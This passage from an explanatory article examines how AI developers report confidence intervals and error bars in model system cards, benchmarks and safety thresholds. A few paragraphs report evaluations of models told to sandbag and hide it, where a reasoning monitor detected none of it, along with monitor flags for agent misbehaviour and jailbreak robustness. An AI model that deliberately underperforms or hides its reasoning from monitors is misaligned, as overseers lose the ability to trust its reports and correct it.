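OpenAI tested whether the training generalizes by taking half of the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to generate training data. A separate score for each half would be more informative about this than the interval on the combined score. The interval is also calculated as if the prompts were independent, although prompts from the same attacker may use the same tricks.

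OpenAI does say how it calculated the error bars for its sandbagging tests, in which it told models to do badly on purpose and checked whether a monitor reading their reasoning would detect it. The charts show 95% Wilson intervals, with three trials for each of 400 questions or 50 software tasks. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, the monitor detected none of the sandbagging on the software tasks.

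The uncertainty around that zero depends on what the formula counts. If it counted all 150 trials as independent, the monitor's true detection rate could be as high as 2.5%. If it counted each of the 50 tasks once, the rate could be as high as 7.1%. The real limit could be higher in both cases, because the formula should count only trials in which the model sandbagged. Either way, the monitor works very badly against a model that tries to hide.

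For some of its monitoring tests, OpenAI does not report results based on fewer than three positive cases, meaning cases of the behaviour that the monitor should catch. This is a low bar, because with three cases the detection rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Even when the monitor catches all three, the Wilson interval is 44% to 100%.

UK AISI estimated the time horizon of models that must answer mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. It found 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its chart shows a 95% bootstrap interval only for Astra. An interval for the ratio of the two horizons would be more useful, since the ratio is the evidence that newer models may need to write down less of their reasoning. UK AISI also warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, which a bootstrap interval would not account for.

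### "Not statistically significant" and "within noise"

Both developers also describe results as noise without giving the numbers in the same passage. OpenAI found that Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on hateful content when tested with harmful requests that combine text and images. It calls this regression "not statistically significant", but the sentence doesn't include the size of the drop, the significance test used or the number of prompts. OpenAI makes similar statements about GPT-6 Sol on extremism and about the smaller GPT-6 Luna on sexual content involving minors and self-harm among teenagers.

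A model may have got worse even if the measured drop is not statistically significant. Suppose an old model handles 196 of 200 prompts safely and a new one handles 190. The drop is 3 points, but it is not significant because the unpaired 95% interval runs from a drop of 6.6 points to a gain of 0.6, which includes zero. Yet failures rose from 4 to 10, and the data are compatible with an even larger increase. For a safety test, the interval is much more informative than whether the drop is significant, because it shows how large a regression the test could have missed.

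OpenAI also applies significance tests unevenly. On its tests for users under 18, GPT-6 Luna did better than its predecessor in five of six categories and worse in the sixth. OpenAI doesn't say whether the five improvements are significant, but it does say that the decline is not. If chance could explain all six differences, the test found no clear change.

OpenAI sometimes uses "significantly" to mean "a lot" rather than "by a statistically significant amount". It calls Astra "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the intervals above suggest this is true in both senses. When a result has no interval, readers can't tell which sense OpenAI means.

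Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as slightly below Mythos 5 on factual questions but "within error bars", and some of its biology scores as within the noise of earlier ones. Anthropic also cited noise as its reason for omitting a borderline audit result on sensitive content from a draft of the card's alignment section. The omission came up when Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 compare the draft with internal discussions.

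That policy is defensible for a document of more than 200 pages, since an audit with many measures will produce some small differences by chance. But if a developer reports only the results that clear a threshold, outsiders can't notice a small regression that recurs in several consecutive models. A table of every measure with its interval would solve this without adding any discussion.

### Scores against safety thresholds

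A missing interval matters most when developers use a score to help decide which safeguards a model needs. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for capabilities that could cause severe harm, OpenAI compares models' scores with "indicative thresholds". It uses four tests to assess whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat. The threshold for three of them is the estimated 80th percentile of expert scores, and for the fourth it is the score earned by the experts' most common answers.

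Astra refuses many of these questions, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a success. The last column of the table gives a Wilson interval for that adjusted score, calculated as if the score came from a single run.

| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as successes | 95% interval for the adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 57.7% to 68.2% |
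| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 36.3% to 54.8% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 79.9% to 95.3% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 55.7% to 70.6% |

OpenAI concludes that Astra is above three of the four thresholds. Two of these results are clear, but for the third, on tacit knowledge (the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down), the interval just includes the threshold. On ProtocolQA, the one test Astra did not pass, the upper end of the interval is just above the threshold, although several trials per question would narrow the interval slightly.

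These uncertainties did not affect OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as having High capability in biology, the more cautious option, and to apply the matching safeguards. But the width of the intervals would matter a great deal if a future model scored just below every threshold. GPT-6 Sol scored just below the threshold on one test, with 79.2% on tacit knowledge against a threshold of 80%, a gap equal to half a question.

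The treatment of refusals changes the scores more than sampling error does, adding 26.7 points on tacit knowledge. Astra's true capability probably lies between the two scores, because it would have got some of the questions it refused wrong.

The thresholds are uncertain too. The one for TroubleshootingBench is the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, which is roughly the third-best score. Another 12 experts could easily have produced a threshold several points higher or lower. The benchmark also has three questions on each of 52 laboratory protocols, so an interval clustered by protocol might be wider than the one in the table. But even if the model always got all three questions on a protocol right or all three wrong, the lower end of the interval would be about 50%, still well above the threshold.

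For a more dangerous level of capability, OpenAI uses tests based on laboratory data. In one, the model predicts how well 1,100 variants of a virus shell will package their contents. Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the real measurements, below the threshold of 0.600. The usual approximation gives an interval of about 0.48 to 0.57, so the choice of variants alone is unlikely to explain why Astra scored below the threshold. The interval does not account for differences between repeated attempts, and OpenAI calls the threshold preliminary.

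### What changed after 2024

OpenAI had explained its intervals more fully in an earlier card. In the system card for o1, a reasoning model it released in December 2024, it described how it calculated 95% intervals for pass@1, the average success rate of single attempts. It used a bootstrap that held the questions fixed:

1. For each question, draw from the model's recorded attempts at that question, with replacement.
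2. Calculate the average score over all the questions.
3. Repeat many times and take the middle 95% of the averages.

OpenAI warned that the intervals could be too narrow for very small datasets because they cover only the randomness in the model's attempts, not the variation between questions. It said this could happen especially when a model nearly always or nearly never solves a question and has had few attempts.

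Suppose a model attempts each of ten test questions four times. It always solves six of them, solves two half the time and never solves the other two, so it scores 70%. The fixed-question bootstrap changes the results for only the two questions it sometimes solves, so the standard error is 3.5 points and the interval is about 7 points either side. For generalized accuracy, the standard error is 13.3 points and the interval is about 26 points either side.

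The bootstrap interval is too narrow even for benchmark accuracy when there are few attempts per question. Resampling K attempts multiplies the standard error by √((K − 1)/K) on average, making it 13% too small with four attempts and 29% too small with two. With one attempt, every resample is identical and the interval has no width.

The o1 card was unusually clear about what its intervals covered. OpenAI switched to Wilson intervals for some tests in the Astra card. But the jailbreak table doesn't state its method, so readers have to infer it from the numbers, and the discussion of biology thresholds compares single scores without error bars.

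Anthropic has moved further since its Claude 3 model card, which gave no range for its GPQA scores, and now draws 95% intervals on many charts. But the captions usually read only "95% CI" and don't specify whether the interval is for the exact tasks or for tasks of that kind. Fable 5.1 scored 86.2% on a chart-reading test with 100 tasks and five runs. On the same assumptions as before, the interval would be about 1.7 points either side for the exact tasks and 5.8 for tasks of that kind. Fable 5 scored 84.2%, so the choice of interval could change how a reader sees the 2-point gap.

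*Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a 2025 model card from Google, says that Google averages over multiple trials on smaller benchmarks "to reduce variance". Google's later *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* repeats this almost word for word. Averaging makes the scores more precise, but readers can't tell how precise, because the sentence omits how many trials Google ran, which benchmarks count as small and how much variance is left.

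Google gives more detail for some tests. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the result on the theory part of the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad is an average of eight runs on nine problems. With nine problems, a confidence interval for generalized accuracy (accuracy on the wider set of similar problems) would be extremely wide. But benchmark accuracy (accuracy on these nine problems) is a natural choice here, because the claim is about gold-medal performance on that year's exam.

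For a physics benchmark in the same document, Google reports pass@8, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem on a single attempt would score about 83% on this measure. An error bar would not show the difference between single-attempt and pass@8 scores, so readers have to check the metric before comparing the score with another developer's.

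Launch posts have less room for details such as error bars. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, who says that the model beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. The quotation doesn't include a range or the number of levels. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games with several levels each, so a proper confidence interval would also have to account for clustering by game.

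### Do the reasons for leaving out intervals hold up?

Cost can't explain most of the missing error bars in these documents, because the developers had already paid for the runs. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its summary table five times, and Google also averages several trials on small benchmarks. Those repeated runs are enough to calculate either kind of interval, which takes a computer less than a second.

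The cost of repeated runs can justify wide confidence intervals, but it is a weaker reason for omitting them. Anthropic ran GMMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, only once. Fable 5.1 scored 94.0% and Fable 5 scored 93.6%, averaged over 42 languages. An interval can still be calculated from a single run, but it should use standard errors clustered by question, because the same questions appear in each language.

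Developers may also think an interval is unnecessary when the gap is large, and sometimes they are right. In one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into 1. The Wilson intervals are wide, at 27% to 65% and 1% to 22%, but they don't overlap. OpenAI gives the counts as well as the percentages, so readers can check this.

A large gap can be real while its size remains very uncertain. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. OpenAI reports this as 53% fewer flags. For two independent counts, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is

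SE = √( 1/34 + 1/73 ) ≈ 0.21

The 95% interval therefore runs from 30% to 69% fewer. For GPT-6 Sol, the counts were 42 and 66, and OpenAI reports 36% fewer flags. That interval runs from 6% to 57% fewer, so the data only narrowly rule out no improvement. The precision of both comparisons depends on the number of flags, so they are less precise than they look from the number of tasks.

The argument that large gaps make error bars unnecessary also fails when the failure rate is zero. In OpenAI's tests of agents in realistic workplaces, Astra's rate of destructive actions was 0.0%, but the table doesn't give the number of attempts. With 100 attempts, the true rate could be as high as 3.7%, and with 1,000 it could be as high as 0.4%. OpenAI warns that a similar zero in another test doesn't show the model would respect every boundary in real use. Reporting the number of attempts would let readers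 quantify part of this uncertainty.

A third possible reason is that rivals' scores often come without intervals, so a table with intervals for only one developer's models would look odd. Anthropic takes its competitors' scores from their system cards or from leaderboards, and Google mostly uses scores the other developers reported. But Meta calculated intervals for its rivals' scores in the Llama 3 report, and the benchmarkers who supplied the rivals' GDPval-AA and ArXivMath scores in Anthropic's card already publish intervals.

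A developer that compares its model with rivals' published scores can't make a paired comparison, and those scores may also reflect different tools or prompts. In Anthropic's own test of tool use, on 108 tasks with three trials each, Fable 5.1 scored 77.8% and Opus 5 scored 80.6%. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with its safety filters on and Opus 5 with them off. The filters stopped four of Fable 5.1's trials, which counted as failures and could account for up to 1.2 points of the 2.8-point gap. If settings can differ this much within one company, a confidence interval on a comparison between companies will often leave out a large part of the error.

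These difficulties do not arise when a developer compares its own models under the same conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI then have every answer from both models, so they could publish the paired difference and its confidence interval for each row of their tables.

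## How to check an error bar in a published evaluation

To check an error bar, a reader needs to know how many questions the test had, how many trials the tester ran and how the tester calculated the bar. Several reporting standards now cover some of these details.

### What reporting standards ask for

The most specific standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) by McCaslin and colleagues, covers only tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Under its 28 criteria, developers should report, among other things, a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, the number of questions, a representative statistic such as the mean or the maximum, and details of any model that graded the answers. A reader could check most error bars with these details.

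*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three developers used versions of the same virology test, but only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for it. Google left out the human experts' scores, which the other two included. None fully described the prompts, tools and other techniques used to elicit the model's best performance. The reports came out before the standard, so they don't show whether it has changed anything.

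The US standards institute NIST announced broader draft guidance, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The guidance is voluntary and is for anyone who tests language models or agents with automated benchmarks. According to ExecutiveGov, in the draft NIST asks testers to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims.

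NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July. The document does not cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers to NIST's draft and other guides for the special problems of testing agents.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary to sign but has more legal weight, because developers who follow it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

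Under the safety chapter of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must evaluate their most advanced models with "high scientific and technical rigour". They can show this with, for example, large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, or repeated runs. The full results go to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees such models. The public gets at most a summary with "high-level descriptions", so signatories need not publish error bars even when their statistics are excellent.

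One rule in the Code depends on measurement error. A developer can skip independent external testing for a given risk if the new model is as safe as an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the earlier model's, "within a negligible margin of error". Under the Code, developers should also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for uncertainty, but the Code does not specify how wide.

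Suppose both models score 60% on a 200-question test. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, so the new model could still be almost 7 points better on questions of that kind. Equal scores on a short test are therefore weak evidence that the new model is no more capable.

### Read the label

The first step is to identify what the bar shows. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo, who created evalstats, examined recent charts from AI developers and found that most had no error bars. Those with error bars almost always showed one standard error or had no clear label. The only report he had seen with 95% intervals was METR's on time horizons.

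This was an informal look at charts Arawjo had seen, many on social media, so it doesn't give a reliable percentage. Anthropic's September 2026 system card is an exception, since it labels the error bars on many of its charts as 95% intervals.

His examples include several kinds of unclear label. Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, printed scores with a ± figure and called it only a "range" on its full leaderboard. Epoch AI labelled the bars in its interactive chart as standard errors in only two of the chart's views. Anthropic described some bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Readers can infer that these bars cover only variation on those exact problems, but they can't tell whether the bars show one standard error or a 95% interval.

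Arawjo argues that error bars of one standard error make readers overconfident, because people tend to treat 68% coverage as near certainty. In his opening example, GPT-5.5 looks like the clear winner because its bar does not overlap the others. When he roughly doubles the bars to show 95% intervals, they overlap.

Suppose two scores have independent errors of the same size. If their one-standard-error bars just touch, two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. If their 95% intervals just touch, the figure is about 0.6%. A reader who looks only for overlap will therefore see too many differences with one-standard-error bars and too few with 95% intervals.

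People can misread an error bar even when it is labelled correctly. Arawjo cites experiments by Correll and Gleicher (2014), who found that people treat values within an error bar as plausible and values beyond it as impossible. On bar charts, people also consider values inside the coloured bar more likely than values the same distance above its top. Arawjo suggests a "smudge plot", which shows the 95% interval in solid colour and fades out towards the 99% and 99.9% intervals. For a large sample, the two wider intervals extend about 2.6 and 3.3 standard errors either side of the score.

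A cautious reader assumes that an unlabeled error bar shows one standard error and doubles it before comparing models. Doubling is not enough if the bar measures only the uncertainty in a model's score on the exact questions in the test and the reader wants to know how the model would do on similar questions.

### Recalculate the figure

The next check is whether the published number is the right size. For a test with n tasks, K trials of each and answers marked right or wrong, the standard error for generalized accuracy should lie between two limits:

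lowest SE = √( p(1 − p) / (n × K) )

highest SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The value for a real test falls between the lowest and the highest. It is lowest if the model has the same chance of success on every task, because the trials then behave like answers to n × K separate questions. It is highest if the model always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, because repeated trials then add no information.

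Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives enough detail to try this on two tests of agents that work in a computer terminal. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks from scientific research. Standard errors below are in percentage points.

| Test | Model | Score | Trials | Lowest SE | Highest SE | Anthropic's SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Mythos 5.1 | 60.9% | 660 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 1.6 to 2 |
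| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 990 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 1.6 to 2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Opus 5 | 52.3% | 990 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 1.6 to 2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Fable 5 | 42.0% | 990 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 1.6 to 2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | 700 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Opus 5 | 29.0% | 840 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Fable 5 | 24.7% | 700 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

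On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the formula for independent trials gives 1.6 points for three models and 1.9 for the fourth, which had fewer trials. That matches Anthropic's range of 1.6 to 2. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the same formula gives less than half of what Anthropic reports.

Anthropic notes that the standard error on the science test is about twice as large despite similar numbers of trials. It attributes most of the uncertainty to differences between the tasks, because each model solves two thirds of them either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. But these differences can only increase a standard error if the formula accounts for them. The formula for independent trials uses only the score and the total number of trials, so it would have given a standard error of 1.6 to 1.9 points on the science test however much the tasks varied.

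Anthropic therefore seems to have used two methods. On the science test, it probably averaged each task's trials first or clustered them by task, while on Terminal-Bench 4.0 it probably pooled all the trials. This is an inference from the numbers, because the card gives no formula for either test. The main alternative explanation, that all 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 are about equally hard for each model, is unlikely because the benchmark's makers describe "a wide spread of difficulty".

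The choice of method makes a large difference. The figures for the science test imply that roughly half the variance is between tasks. If the same is true of Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1's standard error for tasks of that kind is about 4.5 points instead of 1.6, and its 95% interval is ±8.7 points instead of ±3.1.

Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 3.5 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On the same assumption, the interval around that lead is about ±3.1 points for these 66 tasks and ±9 for tasks of this kind, if the models' expected scores have a correlation of 0.5. The lead is then just large enough to show that Fable 5.1 is better on these tasks, but too small to show that it is better on similar ones. Pooling gives ±4.4 points, which is too wide for these 66 tasks and too narrow for similar tasks.

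The limits can also help to interpret an error bar that has no label. Terminal-Bench's leaderboard for version 2.1, which has 89 tasks, gives GPT-5.5 a score of 83.4% ± 2.2. The command for running the test specifies five trials per task, so the standard error for tasks of this kind should lie between 1.8 and 3.9 points. The ±2.2 can't be a 95% interval, because that would extend at least 3.5 points either side of the score.

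Three readings remain:

- It could be one standard error for tasks of this kind, but only if 86% of the variance is within tasks, which would make the agent remarkably inconsistent.
- It could be a 95% interval for these exact tasks, if about 40% of the variance is within them.
- It could be the standard deviation between single runs, if about 31% of the variance is within tasks.

The last two are more plausible, given how consistent models were on the science test. If either is right, the figure leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

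A second copy of a result can also serve as a check. The leaderboard gives GPT-5.5 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 83.1%. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists the same two models, in the same agent harnesses but with different dates, at 83.2% and 83.8%. The order is reversed, which is unsurprising for such a small gap.

### Look for errors that the interval leaves out

The effect of the setup, which no sampling interval covers, can be much larger than the sampling error.

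Testers have measured some of these effects by changing only one part of the setup. Anthropic varied computing resources in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared scores before and after repairing faulty tasks. Epoch AI compared hosting companies, prompts and agent harnesses, and The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives figures from Epoch AI's charts.

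| What changed | Test and model | Effect on the score | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company hosting the model | GPQA Diamond, GLM-4.6 | About 80% to below 40% | Epoch AI |
| Programming interface | tau-bench, a MiniMax model | 23 points | MiniMax |
| Agent harness | SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2 Thinking | Up to 15 points | Epoch AI |
| Agent harness | SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 | Up to 11 points | Epoch AI |
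| Repairs to faulty tasks | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 19 agents | Up to 12 points | Buchanan and colleagues |
| Computing resources | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points | Anthropic |
| Prompt and temperature | GPQA Diamond, gpt-oss | 74% to 80%, not significant | Epoch AI |

For comparison, single runs on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points in tests by Bjarnason and colleagues. Most of these figures are the largest effects the testers found, so a typical difference between two setups will be smaller.

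**Hosting company.** Testers often run open models through a company other than the developer. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers short, returned empty ones or refused requests when traffic was high. One host ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so gpt-oss scored the same at all three levels. These problems were more common with newer models, so scores from a model's first days are especially doubtful.

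The gap of over 40 points for GLM-4.6 overstates the usual problem, because Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers. It normally makes sure that no errors remain in its published scores, but a less careful tester could publish a score that includes them. Readers can check which host the tester used and whether the score roughly matches one from the developer's own service.

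**Computing resources.** An agent that writes and runs software can fail a task because the test machine runs out of memory or processing power. According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of resources. Extra resources mainly prevented spurious failures, up to about three times the specified amount. Beyond that, they helped agents solve problems they could not solve before.

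Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of trials to fail with strict resource limits, 2.1% with three times the resources and 0.5% with no limits. Testers can fix this by allowing some headroom. A harder problem is that a generous machine makes the test itself easier, and neither strict nor generous limits are obviously correct. According to a summary of Anthropic's post, *Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability*, readers should doubt gaps of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented their configurations.

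Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0. It ran the tasks with resources to spare, then chose limits that did not affect the results, and gave agents eight hours per task. Timeouts and errors became rarer, although Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or exceeded its output limit. Anthropic expects results to depend much less than before on which company supplies the test machines, but says this may still affect a few tasks.

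Developers often test their models in their own agent harness, while independent testers may use the same one for every model. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's makers. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. GPT-5.5 is therefore 0.3 points ahead when each model uses its developer's harness and 2.2 points behind when both use Terminus 2.

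Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out how much a model can do. A reader comparing two scores should check that both come from the same kind of test.

**Judge model.** When a second model grades the answers, its mistakes become part of the score. Epoch AI says that the choice of judge can have a "sizable" impact but gives no figure. The effect is easy to calculate if the judge's error rates are known. If the judge accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, a model with a true score of p receives

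observed score = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose the true score is 60%. A lenient judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones gives 61.0%. A strict judge that accepts 2% and rejects 10% gives 54.8%. The 6-point gap would remain however many questions the test had. If people have regraded a sample of the answers, a tester can estimate a and b and reverse the calculation:

p = (observed score − a) / (1 − a − b)

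The corrected score needs a wider interval because a and b are also estimates. Under STREAM, developers should report whether they compared the judge with human graders or other judges. Readers need at least that information to assess this error.

Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some had instructions that did not match the tests, and others relied on outside software that had since changed. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking of the 19 agents (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.958). Faults that affect all models similarly distort their scores more than the comparison between them.

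An easier version of a test can hide a real improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on the virology test when they had to pick one correct answer. According to Reed and colleagues, the test's makers later had both models identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. A confidence interval around either 59% score would not have shown that scores on the easier version might have reached their ceiling.

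If a reader can estimate how much scores vary between reasonable setups, they can add this to the sampling error. With τ as the standard deviation between setups, the standard error of one score becomes

SE_total = √( SE² + τ² )

If two scores each have a standard error of 1.6 points and their errors are independent, a gap of 4.4 points is significant at the 5% level. The gap has to be 9.4 points if the testers chose their setups independently and the choice of setup adds variation with a standard deviation (τ) of 3 points to each score. Published evaluations rarely contain enough information to estimate τ, so the best comparison is usually one in which a single tester ran both models with the same setup.
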